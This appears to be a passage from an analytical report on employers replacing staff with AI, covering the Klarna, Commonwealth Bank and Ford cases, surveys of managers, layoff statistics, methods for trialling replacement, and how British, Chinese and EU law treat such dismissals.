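Customers then complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. In mid-2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna would use people for "VIP service" while AI handled the easy questions. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes how the company began recruiting agents from among its own customers, who already know the product and can log in when demand rises.

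Klarna did not go back to its old arrangement, though. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue 27% higher than a year earlier, and adjusted operating income had more than tripled to $91 million. (The "AI-assistant" that Klarna announced in November 2026 is a different product, which shops on the customer's behalf.)

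The replacement has lasted for easy questions. Klarna's AI assistant took over most customer service chats in early 2024, and by the company's figures it was doing more work two years later. A company would be unlikely to keep expanding a service that was driving its customers away. But the evidence comes almost entirely from Klarna, which wants investors to think well of its technology, and the company's profits depend on many things besides customer service.

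The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because the assistant and the agents probably get different questions. In this invented example, the assistant handles mostly easy chats and passes most of the hard ones to agents.

| | Satisfied after an easy chat | Satisfied after a hard chat | Share of chats that are easy | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 80% | 20% | 95% | 77% |
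| Agents | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% |

The assistant scores slightly better overall, although it does worse on both kinds of chat. Klarna's comparison of two minutes with 11 could mislead in the same way if the assistant's chats were simpler than the ones agents used to handle. A company might still accept worse service to save a lot of money, but it would want to know that the service was worse.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

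In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced job cuts that it linked to a new AI system for answering the phone. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that the cuts covered 90 roles, including 45 in the team that takes customers' calls. The bank's measure was the number of calls, which it said the bot had reduced by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

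Staff told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about its call volumes.

On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. The bank apologised and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment. According to *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union's announcement of the reversal, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

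Both sides may have been right about the calls. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, and the number would have grown to 54,000 without the bot. If the bot takes 2,000 of them, staff answer 52,000, which is fewer than they would have answered without it but still more than before.

Even if calls had really fallen by 2,000 a week, that would be a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of those calls. If they spend only half their time on the phone, that is about 26 minutes a call, which seems long for the simple enquiries that a bot would take over first. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, or may have expected the bot to take many more calls later. If not, it could have found the problem with simple arithmetic.

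By late 2026 the bank had a much more elaborate way of deciding what work it needed. It had split every role into tasks and the skills they require, and was spending about $90 million over three years on preparing its workforce, according to *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026). More than 34,000 employees had used its career platform, which suggests other roles they could move into. Neely, a consultant, thinks planning by task is the right approach. But a list of tasks would not have prevented the 2025 mistake, because the bank knew what its call staff did but misjudged how much of that work there would be.

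The bank has also kept cutting jobs. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports 172 more technology job cuts in September, which brought the year's total to over 1,000 by the union's count. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles, and it attributes the changes to customers' needs, technology and new ways of working. In July the union accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India, which it denied.

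### Ford's experienced engineers

In early 2023, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said, "It takes us 25% more engineers to do the same work" (Bove, 2023, *Ford's CEO is the new face of a more 'efficient' corporate America*). He hinted at more layoffs but did not connect them with AI. His figure assumes that the work really is the same, so it would count the extra engineers as waste even if some of them were catching faults that would otherwise have reached customers.

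Ford also used documents as a substitute for its engineers' knowledge. In June 2026 Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get high quality "by just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements". Design requirements state what a part has to do, but an engineer who has worked on several generations of a car may also know which parts met their requirements and still failed.

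Accounts differ on what Ford cut. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, writes that Ford dismissed quality inspectors in favour of AI and soon regretted it. An AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), repeats this claim and links the dismissals to 94 recalls.

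Ford's own account is weaker. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), Poon said many of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems, but was vague about why. Ford has cut salaried jobs several times since 2020, so some probably lost their jobs, and others may have retired or found better ones. The dates don't fit the stronger story very well either. Bradley traces the move to AI to an earnings call in late 2025, when Ford mentioned 900 AI cameras for spotting defects. By then Ford had been recruiting experienced engineers for about two years, although it may have used other automated systems earlier.

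Ford added about 350 of these specialists over three years. Some were former Ford employees and others came from suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Ford's own statement, reported by Motor1, also counts internal promotions, so not all of the 350 were rehires. The specialists train junior staff, lead troubleshooting sessions and reprogram the AI tools. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, confirmed that the automated quality systems had not been producing the expected results (Quartz, 2026).

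In 2026 Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars, its best result in 16 years. That is encouraging, but the survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford didn't test the specialists' contribution separately from its other changes. Ford also hasn't given up on AI. Poon said that the most experienced people had to train the tools, and Bradley points out that nobody knows what will happen to those people once they have done so. This is another case of the codifier's curse, though Ford may be more cautious after its previous attempt to manage without such people.

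### Bad measurement and weak machines

A company can regret replacing staff with AI because the AI was not good enough or because managers misjudged the work. A better model may solve the first problem, but it will not correct the managers' misjudgment.

Commonwealth Bank mismeasured its need for call staff. It would have needed the 45 people even if the bot worked exactly as intended. A bank's own systems record overtime and rising call numbers, but the people who decided on the cuts either didn't look at them or didn't take them seriously. The case is therefore not evidence that call staff do valuable work that nobody records.

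Klarna's main problem was a weak product. Its assistant couldn't answer complicated questions in 2024, though a newer model could presumably answer many of them. Klarna may also have measured satisfaction poorly, since it reported no drop while customers were complaining. Average satisfaction can stay level while a small group with difficult problems gets much worse service. Klarna would have to publish separate scores for easy and difficult questions to show whether this happened.

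Of the three cases, Ford's is the best example of important knowledge missing from the records. Its tools had the design requirements, but these were not enough. Ford has not said that it dismissed anyone because a machine could match their output, so its experience shows what a machine may lack after people leave, not that a company was misled into replacing them. The failure could even be explained by a weak product, which Ford is now improving with better information.

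### Why reversals are a poor guide

Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how often replacement fails, because companies that reverse the decision are much more likely to make the news. Suppose 100 companies replace staff with AI. Sixty gain from it, 30 lose money without realising why, and ten notice the damage and reverse the decision. If newspapers cover eight of the reversals and four of the other 90 companies, two-thirds of the stories will be about reversals, although only one company in ten reversed.

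A perfect count of reversals, by contrast, would understate the failures, finding ten in this example and missing 30. A company reverses its decision only if it finds out that something has gone wrong, and in the three cases the signs were hard to overlook: unanswered phones, complaining customers and faulty cars. Commonwealth Bank also had a union whose members could see the calls coming in. If a company loses a support agent who used to warn the engineers about bugs, it may just have more bugs that nobody connects with the agent's departure. Public reversals therefore probably underrepresent losses of unrecorded work, which are the most relevant to whether records can be trusted.

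Successful replacements can also go unreported. A company that replaces a data-entry team without trouble has little reason to announce it, unless it wants to impress investors, and may prefer to avoid bad publicity. Commonwealth Bank originally planned to cut 90 roles, and the union's announcement of victory covered 45 of them.

Several surveys, which don't depend on newspapers, have asked employers whether they regretted AI layoffs or rehired people afterwards. These surveys rely on what respondents say about their own companies, and firms with something to sell often pay for them. For example, SHL, which ran one in October 2026, sells tests for choosing staff and benefits if its customers think other employers have dismissed too many people.

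The headline numbers can also exaggerate how much rehiring took place. Suppose 100 companies each cut 50 jobs because of AI, and 30 of them later rehire one person each. A survey could accurately report that 30% of the companies had rehired, even though only 30 of the 5,000 jobs, or 0.6%, had come back. "Rehired" might mean the same person in the same job, or somebody new in a different one. Many companies also recruit again after ordinary layoffs, so researchers would need to compare the two kinds of layoffs before blaming AI for the regret.

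### How managers say they would choose

Managers distinguish between simple and complicated work when someone describes it to them. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested this by surveying German manufacturing and information firms between June and August 2026. They sent the questionnaire to chief executives and received 1,435 usable replies.

Each respondent imagined that the firm needed more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. For half of them, chosen at random, this was standardised work, such as maintaining data or handling recurring customer enquiries. For the other half, it was work that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, as in preparing recommendations for individual clients. The respondents then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another junior employee,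 and how important human review of the AI's output would be.

| Question | Standardised work (average out of 5) | Effect of complexity | Firms in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring | 3.21 | −0.54 | 1,210 |
| Importance of human review | 4.32 | +0.15 | 1,205 |

Complexity made managers clearly less willing to use AI, but their average willingness for complex work was still about 2.7, only slightly below the middle of the scale. Complexity had a smaller effect on how important they thought human review was, partly because they already rated it very important for simple work, so the ratings had little room to rise.

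Managers who used AI at least several times a week also rated replacement 0.39 points more likely than those who used it less, after adjustment for other differences among managers and firms. Unlike the effect of complexity, this is only a correlation. Frequent users may have known better what AI could do, or people who like AI may both use it more and trust it more.

In the experiment, Rost and Stephany told managers whether the work needed judgement. Companies normally have to work this out themselves, and this is the step where they are most likely to go wrong. A manager comparing a claims handler with a machine might have to rely on records that count checking an invoice and recognising a crooked garage each as one closed claim. Managers who would protect complicated work may still cut it if it looks standardised. Rost and Stephany also asked about a hypothetical new hire, whom a firm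 can decide against without dismissing anyone or losing anything it already has. Only about one in eight of the firms contacted took part.

Before they read the scenario, the respondents also predicted how AI would affect their firms' hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For junior staff, 31% expected less hiring and 5.5% expected more, while for experienced staff, 25% expected less and 10% expected more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the machines, but on balance managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

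### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is an average of about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so even if all the AI layoffs were in the US, they would make up only about 0.3% of the monthly total.

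The count relies on companies' own explanations, and they can have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A chief executive may prefer talking to investors about new technology to talking about weak sales or earlier overhiring. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of "trying to dress up job cuts as innovation".

Companies can also have reasons not to mention AI when they explain job cuts. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, said that a plan to cut more than 500 roles in 2025 did not result from its greater use of AI, Information Age reported. That may be true, but a company that expects trouble with unions or politicians would have a reason to say so even if it were false. Layoff counts also exclude jobs that companies leave empty when people resign. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, announced layoffs could stay low while the effect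 on employment grew large.

In Australian banking, it is particularly hard to separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring. The union estimates that more than 10,000 jobs disappeared in two years, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), published on the eve of parliamentary hearings. ANZ alone shed 3,500 people in a year, while its profit rose by 23%. The union and the politician chairing the hearings blamed both AI and the transfer of work abroad. Both reduce the Australian headcount, but they have quite different implications for replaceability, because a person still does the job when it moves to India.

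In Rost and Stephany's survey, 42% of firms whose revenue was falling and likely to keep falling expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors, compared with 28.5% of firms with flat or mixed revenue. Some managers in struggling firms may be crediting AI with savings they would have had to make anyway. But about 40% of firms with steadily growing revenue also expected AI to reduce junior hiring, so poor business can't be the whole explanation. Only 150 growing firms answered the question, and all the answers were forecasts, not decisions.

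### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment statistics don't depend on what companies choose to announce. Many researchers have studied young workers, who tend to do the simpler tasks that AI can take over. Firms can also stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. The results conflict, as Rost and Stephany explain in their review of work published up to November 2026.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Another study reports a similar decline among young workers in Sweden.

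Remote work may explain part of the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring. Most jobs that people can do from home involve a computer, so they also tend to be exposed to AI. When Lambert and Schindler considered both factors together, the link weakened. Companies might, for example, have become reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs because training them at a distance is harder. In Germany, after accounting for remote work and the recession, Arntz and co-authors found that the remaining association between AI exposure and young people's employment was negative but could have been due to chance. They consider the recession the main cause.

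Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the fall in exposed occupations, since a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may now work in a shop or stay at university. Ando and co-authors found that online job adverts for exposed occupations in a sample of 110 economies fell relative to others after ChatGPT came out, but the decline was not significantly steeper for junior jobs than for senior ones.

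On this evidence, AI has probably reduced demand for some kinds of work, but it is less certain that beginners have suffered most or that AI explains most of their difficulties. We can't tell from these statistics whether employers were right to hire fewer people. A firm that stops hiring juniors because a machine writes adequate summaries will see the saving in its next accounts, but the harm may not appear for years. Rost and Stephany ask where firms will find experienced workers if AI does the tasks that beginners used to learn from. Ford could recruit people who had been through many product cycles only because employers had given them their first jobs decades earlier.

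## How can a claim that a worker is replaceable be tested?

An employer can test whether a machine could replace its claims handlers by giving the machine some of their claims and comparing its results with theirs. But the comparison has to cover work the employer has never measured, and some of the harm may take a year or more to appear.

### Running a trial

The employer should start by asking the people who receive the handlers' work, such as the fraud team and the new recruits, since handlers may exaggerate or overlook what they do. General praise isn't much use, but if a fraud investigator can list six tips from handlers in the past month, and what came of each, the employer can count such tips during the trial.

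If the handlers' usual measures are claims closed and customer ratings, the trial should also measure outcomes such as fraud detected and how long recruits take to be able to work alone. The employer should list the outcomes before seeing any results. Otherwise a manager who favours the machine can pick the ones on which it did well.

The employer then randomly assigns each new claim to the machine or a handler before anyone has looked at it. If a supervisor chose, the machine would probably get the easy claims. When the machine passes a claim to a person, the claim stays in the machine's group, and the person's time counts as part of the machine's cost.

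A trial that assigns individual claims at random undercounts work that benefits many claims at once. Suppose a handler warns the fraud team about a garage, and the team then catches the garage's next five invoices, three of which had gone to the machine. The warning improves both groups' results, so the trial understates the handler's contribution. An insurer with 12 offices could instead switch six of them to the machine, chosen at random, and compare fraud losses, but with so few offices only a large effect could be distinguished from chance. Having the fraud team record the source of each tip would be cheaper.

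Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose that organisations keep a record of each process they hand to AI. It would describe how people did the work before, what the AI may decide, when people step in, what goes wrong, and the total effort, including checking and repair. The record should reveal what they call "work shifted elsewhere in the workflow". For instance, a claims department's figures may improve when AI writes its decision letters, even if the letters are confusing and the phone team gets more calls as a result.

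Their paper came out of a workshop, and nobody has yet shown that such records lead to better decisions. But the records could supply information that current statistics lack. In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, and Wu and colleagues point out that the figures don't include the full cost of checking, exceptions and rework.

Some harms take longer to appear than any practical trial can last. An insurer might need a year to see whether customers renew their policies, and several years to see whether its junior staff are still learning enough to catch the machine's mistakes. The model it tested may be out of date within months, but the insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole trial for each new one. The value of a fraud tip doesn't depend on which model the insurer uses, so it can keep that estimate and retest only the machine.

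The employer should also avoid steps that it can't easily undo. It could move handlers to a backlog of old claims instead of dismissing them. After a switch, it could still send one routine claim in 20 to a person, to continue the comparison and keep a few people in practice. Ford's experience suggests that rebuilding a group of experienced staff can take years.

### Most of the claims, half of the work

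Suppose ten handlers settle 37,500 claims a year. Each handler costs $60,000 a year and spends 1,500 hours on claims, which comes to $40 an hour. A trial finds that a machine can handle 80% of the claims for $3 each. A manager might conclude that the company needs eight fewer handlers. That would save $480,000 in wages, or $390,000 after paying $90,000 for the machine.

But the machine handles the quick claims, which take a person 15 minutes each. The other 20% take an hour each and account for half of the original labour. People also have to check the machine's decisions and correct the 5% that are wrong.

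| Work left for people | Claims | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling difficult claims | 7,500 | 60 minutes | 7,500 |
| Checking the machine's decisions | 30,000 | 3 minutes | 1,500 |
| Correcting its mistakes | 1,500 | 60 minutes | 1,500 |
| **Total** | | | **10,500** |

This is enough work for seven handlers, so the company can do without three of its ten. It saves $180,000 in wages and pays $90,000 for the machine, so its net saving is $90,000, less than a quarter of what the manager expected. If it had dismissed eight handlers, the remaining two would have had three and a half times as much work as they could do.

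The company still has to subtract the value of any unrecorded work it loses. If only the three departing handlers' work is lost, the change is worthwhile as long as that work was worth less than $30,000 a year per handler. But suppose handlers spotted dishonest garages by reading hundreds of routine invoices. Once the machine reads the invoices, all ten handlers may stop providing tips, including the seven who stay. The change would then lose money if the tips had been worth more than $9,000 a year per handler.

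### Adding the risk of mistakes

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give a rule for comparing a person and a machine on a single task. Moving the task to the machine reduces the organisation's total cost, with risk included, if and only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR.

C is the person's cost and R is the person's risk, which includes errors, absence and resignation. C′ and R′ are the machine's cost and risk. The machine's risk is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the organisation's reputation. The factor λ converts risk into money and is larger for more cautious organisations. The machine's cost includes a share of its development cost, so a system that is too expensive for one office may be worthwhile for 40.

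In the insurer's case, a routine claim costs $10 if a handler settles it. With the machine, it costs $3 for the software, $2 for checking and an average of $2 for corrections, or $7 in all. Suppose that one machine decision in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit costing $5,000, compared with one in 5,000 for handlers. The average loss from lawsuits is $5 a claim for the machine and $1 for a handler. If λ is 1, the full cost is $7 + $5 = $12 for the machine and $10 + $1 = $11 for the handler. Counting lawsuits therefore makes the machine $1 more expensive than the handler instead of $3 cheaper.

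The insurer might still use the machine for small claims, which rarely end in court. Banerjee and colleagues show that differences in risk between tasks can keep both people and machines in an organisation, even without a rule reserving a share of the work for people.

The rule's arithmetic is sound, but Banerjee and colleagues take the risks as given, so somebody else has to estimate them. They also compare the person and the machine on one task, ignoring the rest of the organisation. In a strong job bundle, an employer would have to count the damage to other tasks, such as the lost fraud tips, as part of the machine's cost.

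### What a trial costs and when to skip it

Rare harms require the largest samples to test for. By the usual statistical standards, the insurer would need about 15,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one lawsuit in 1,000 and one in 5,000. That is a full year's routine claims. Detecting a rise in complaints from 10% to 15% would take only about 700 claims in each group, which would arrive in less than three weeks.

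During a trial, the company pays for the machine and keeps all its staff, so it has to put off most of the savings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the trial is to change the decision. Suppose a manager sees a 70% chance that replacing staff would gain $90,000 a year and a 30% chance that it would lose $150,000 because of work nobody has counted. Going ahead without a trial would gain an average of

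0.7 × $90,000 − 0.3 × $150,000 = $18,000 a year.

A perfectly accurate trial would let the company avoid the loss, raising the average to $63,000, so the trial is worth up to $45,000 for every year the decision would stand. It is worth less if the company would soon notice a bad result and could easily reverse the change. A trial would rarely be worthwhile for a part-time post that costs $5,000 a year.

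Sometimes comparing outputs is enough. Wu and colleagues suggest deciding how much to delegate to AI by asking whether a qualified person can tell when the output is wrong, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. Transcribing market research interviews does well on all three, because anyone can check the transcript against the recording, errors are easy to fix, and a misspelt name seldom matters.

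These questions concern the task, but the employer also needs to know whether the job includes anything else. If a freelancer just receives recordings and sends back transcripts, comparing 20 of them with a machine's would probably be enough to test the claim. But an employee might also tell the researchers when several customers have misunderstood a question. Comparing transcripts would miss that, but the employer could learn about it by asking the researchers, which would take ten minutes.

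### Who has to prove it

Most employers will never run a full trial, so it matters who has to produce evidence. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff in a memo that any team wanting extra people or resources would first have to show why AI could not do the job (Fortune, 2025). The company would also add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*.

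This rule is more reasonable for hiring than it would be for dismissals. A company that tries AI before filling a new post doesn't lose anyone's knowledge, and it can still hire someone if the AI fails. The rule may also restrain managers who hire out of habit.

The Shopify CEO's memo requires teams to show that AI cannot do the work, which is almost impossible. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* objects that "you can't prove a negative." A team can show that AI failed on 20 cases, but someone can always suggest better instructions or next month's model. This is also the wrong test, because AI might be able to do the work but cost more overall than a person. It would be more useful to ask a team to try AI for a month and report the total cost, including the team's own time.

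Requiring teams to prove that they need a person rather than AI also favours work that leaves documents. Suppose two teams each want to hire one person. One needs somebody to process 4,000 returned parcels a month, and can show that AI got 300 of them wrong. The other wants somebody to get to know its biggest customers, so that they will complain before they leave. That team has only a couple of anecdotes as evidence, and AI can send customers friendly emails. The first team is likely to get its new employee even if the second would have gained more from one. The company may never discover the mistake, because customers who leave won't tell it that another employee could have kept them.

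Putting the burden of proof on whoever favours the machine would also be unfair, because nobody can prove that a worker does nothing useful beyond what the records show. The analyst whose sales report nobody reads would be safe whether or not the phone calls to branches helped anyone. It would be fairer to ask each person for the evidence they can best provide. The manager who wants the machine would work out its full cost, including checking and repairs. The worker would list the work that the measures leave out, and the people who benefit from that work would say whether the list was accurate. A trial would be necessary only if they still disagreed and enough money was at stake.

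### What British tribunals examine

A dismissed worker can sometimes make the employer justify the decision to a tribunal or court. In Britain, section 139 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a dismissal as redundancy if it happens wholly or mainly because a business has less need "for employees to carry out work of a particular kind", or expects to have less. If software settles an insurer's claims, the insurer has less need for employees to do that work, even if it receives as many claims as ever. The idea is much older than AI. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, cites a case in which Epsom College made a plumber redundant after it put in a new heating system.

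The employer has to show that redundancy was the real reason for the dismissal and that it acted reasonably. According to Bird & Bird's *Managing Employee AI Use in Redundancy Consultations*, acting reasonably means warning employees early, selecting them fairly, consulting them before reaching a decision and looking for other jobs they could do. Clyde & Co's *AI-driven transformation and workforce restructuring in the UK* (2026) points out that an employee can win on these grounds even if the business needed to cut jobs. In *Mr G Quinlan vs Millbrook Healthcare Ltd*, an Employment Tribunal case that didn't involve AI, a senior business analyst won a claim for unfair dismissal even though the tribunal thought there was an 80% chance that he would have been dismissed under a fair procedure.

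Tribunals look beyond procedure. The issues listed in the Employment Tribunal's *R Rokitowska v PrimaryBid Limited* include whether the dismissal met the definition of redundancy. But this tests whether the employer needed fewer employees, and a machine can reduce that need even if it does the work worse than they did. An expected fall in that need is enough, so an employer can also make workers redundant before the machine has done any of the work.

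The consultation is a better time for employees to question whether the machine can do their work, because the employer must then consider what they say. A claims handler could bring the fraud team's list of tips, or ask who will deal with the claims the machine gets wrong. The employer can still go ahead if it considers these points and disagrees.

### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

Chinese courts have been tougher on employers, for reasons that have little to do with how well the machines worked. Under Chinese law, an employer can end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In three cases published between December 2025 and July 2026, employers lost after arguing that adopting AI was such a change.

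The first case concerned a man who had collected map data for a company in Beijing since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection and closed his department. Arbitrators and two courts found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own decision and a foreseeable part of doing business, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). 环球网's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* reports that the arbitrators' examples of a real change in circumstances included natural disasters and new laws that force a company to move or stop production. They said that by dismissing the worker, the company had made him bear a normal risk of technological progress.

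In Hangzhou, a man surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking language models' output, until language models took over the checking. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that his employer offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. A court found that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty and had not shown that the contract was impossible to continue, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). The court also considered the offer unreasonable because it meant a 40% pay cut. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the ruling has special status as a model for later cases.

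The courts in Guangzhou came closest to asking whether the work still needed a person. A technology company there dismissed a graphic designer, Wei, saying that an AI drawing tool could do the job alone. Arbitrators accepted this, but two courts ruled for Wei, according to 许 (2026), in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*. The company still had a post for designers who could handle complicated projects from start to finish, so it still needed design skills. It had not trained Wei for such work or seriously discussed a transfer. The courts ordered the company to pay some 35,000 yuan on top of the roughly 41,000 it had already paid.

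Even in Guangzhou, the courts considered whether the company had another use for Wei's skills, not whether the tool's drawings were as good as Wei's. In the Beijing and Hangzhou cases, nobody seems to have disputed that AI had taken over the work. Showing that the machine could do the job would therefore not have won these employers their cases.

The rulings don't ban replacement. Taylor Wessing notes that an employer can still agree terms with the worker, and that another article of the same law allows redundancies after major technological innovation. The courts were mainly deciding who should bear the cost of the change. An employer can satisfy them on that point by paying the worker properly and still be wrong about what the machine can do.

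### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

The directive (available on EUR-Lex) requires a human being to take any decision to end a worker's contract or close their account. If software took or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must also disclose the main factors its software uses and the weight given to each.

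These rules could help a rider whose rating fell because of a fault in the app. They don't require anyone to check whether a machine could do the rider's job, and they leave national dismissal procedures unchanged. The person who makes the final decision may rely on the same ratings as the software, and so overlook the same work that the ratings don't capture.

The directive does let workers' representatives bring in an expert of their choice when a platform consults them about new monitoring or decision-making software. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate. The expert could ask what the ratings leave out before the platform starts using them.

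The EU's AI Act applies to employers more generally. It treats software for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers as high-risk, and employers who use such software will have to arrange human oversight and inform the workers affected. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

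The Act's employment rules cover software used to evaluate workers but not its use to replace them. The rules would apply to an insurer that used AI to choose which three of its ten handlers to dismiss. If the insurer dismissed all ten because AI could write their letters, the rules would not require it to show that the handlers did nothing but write letters.
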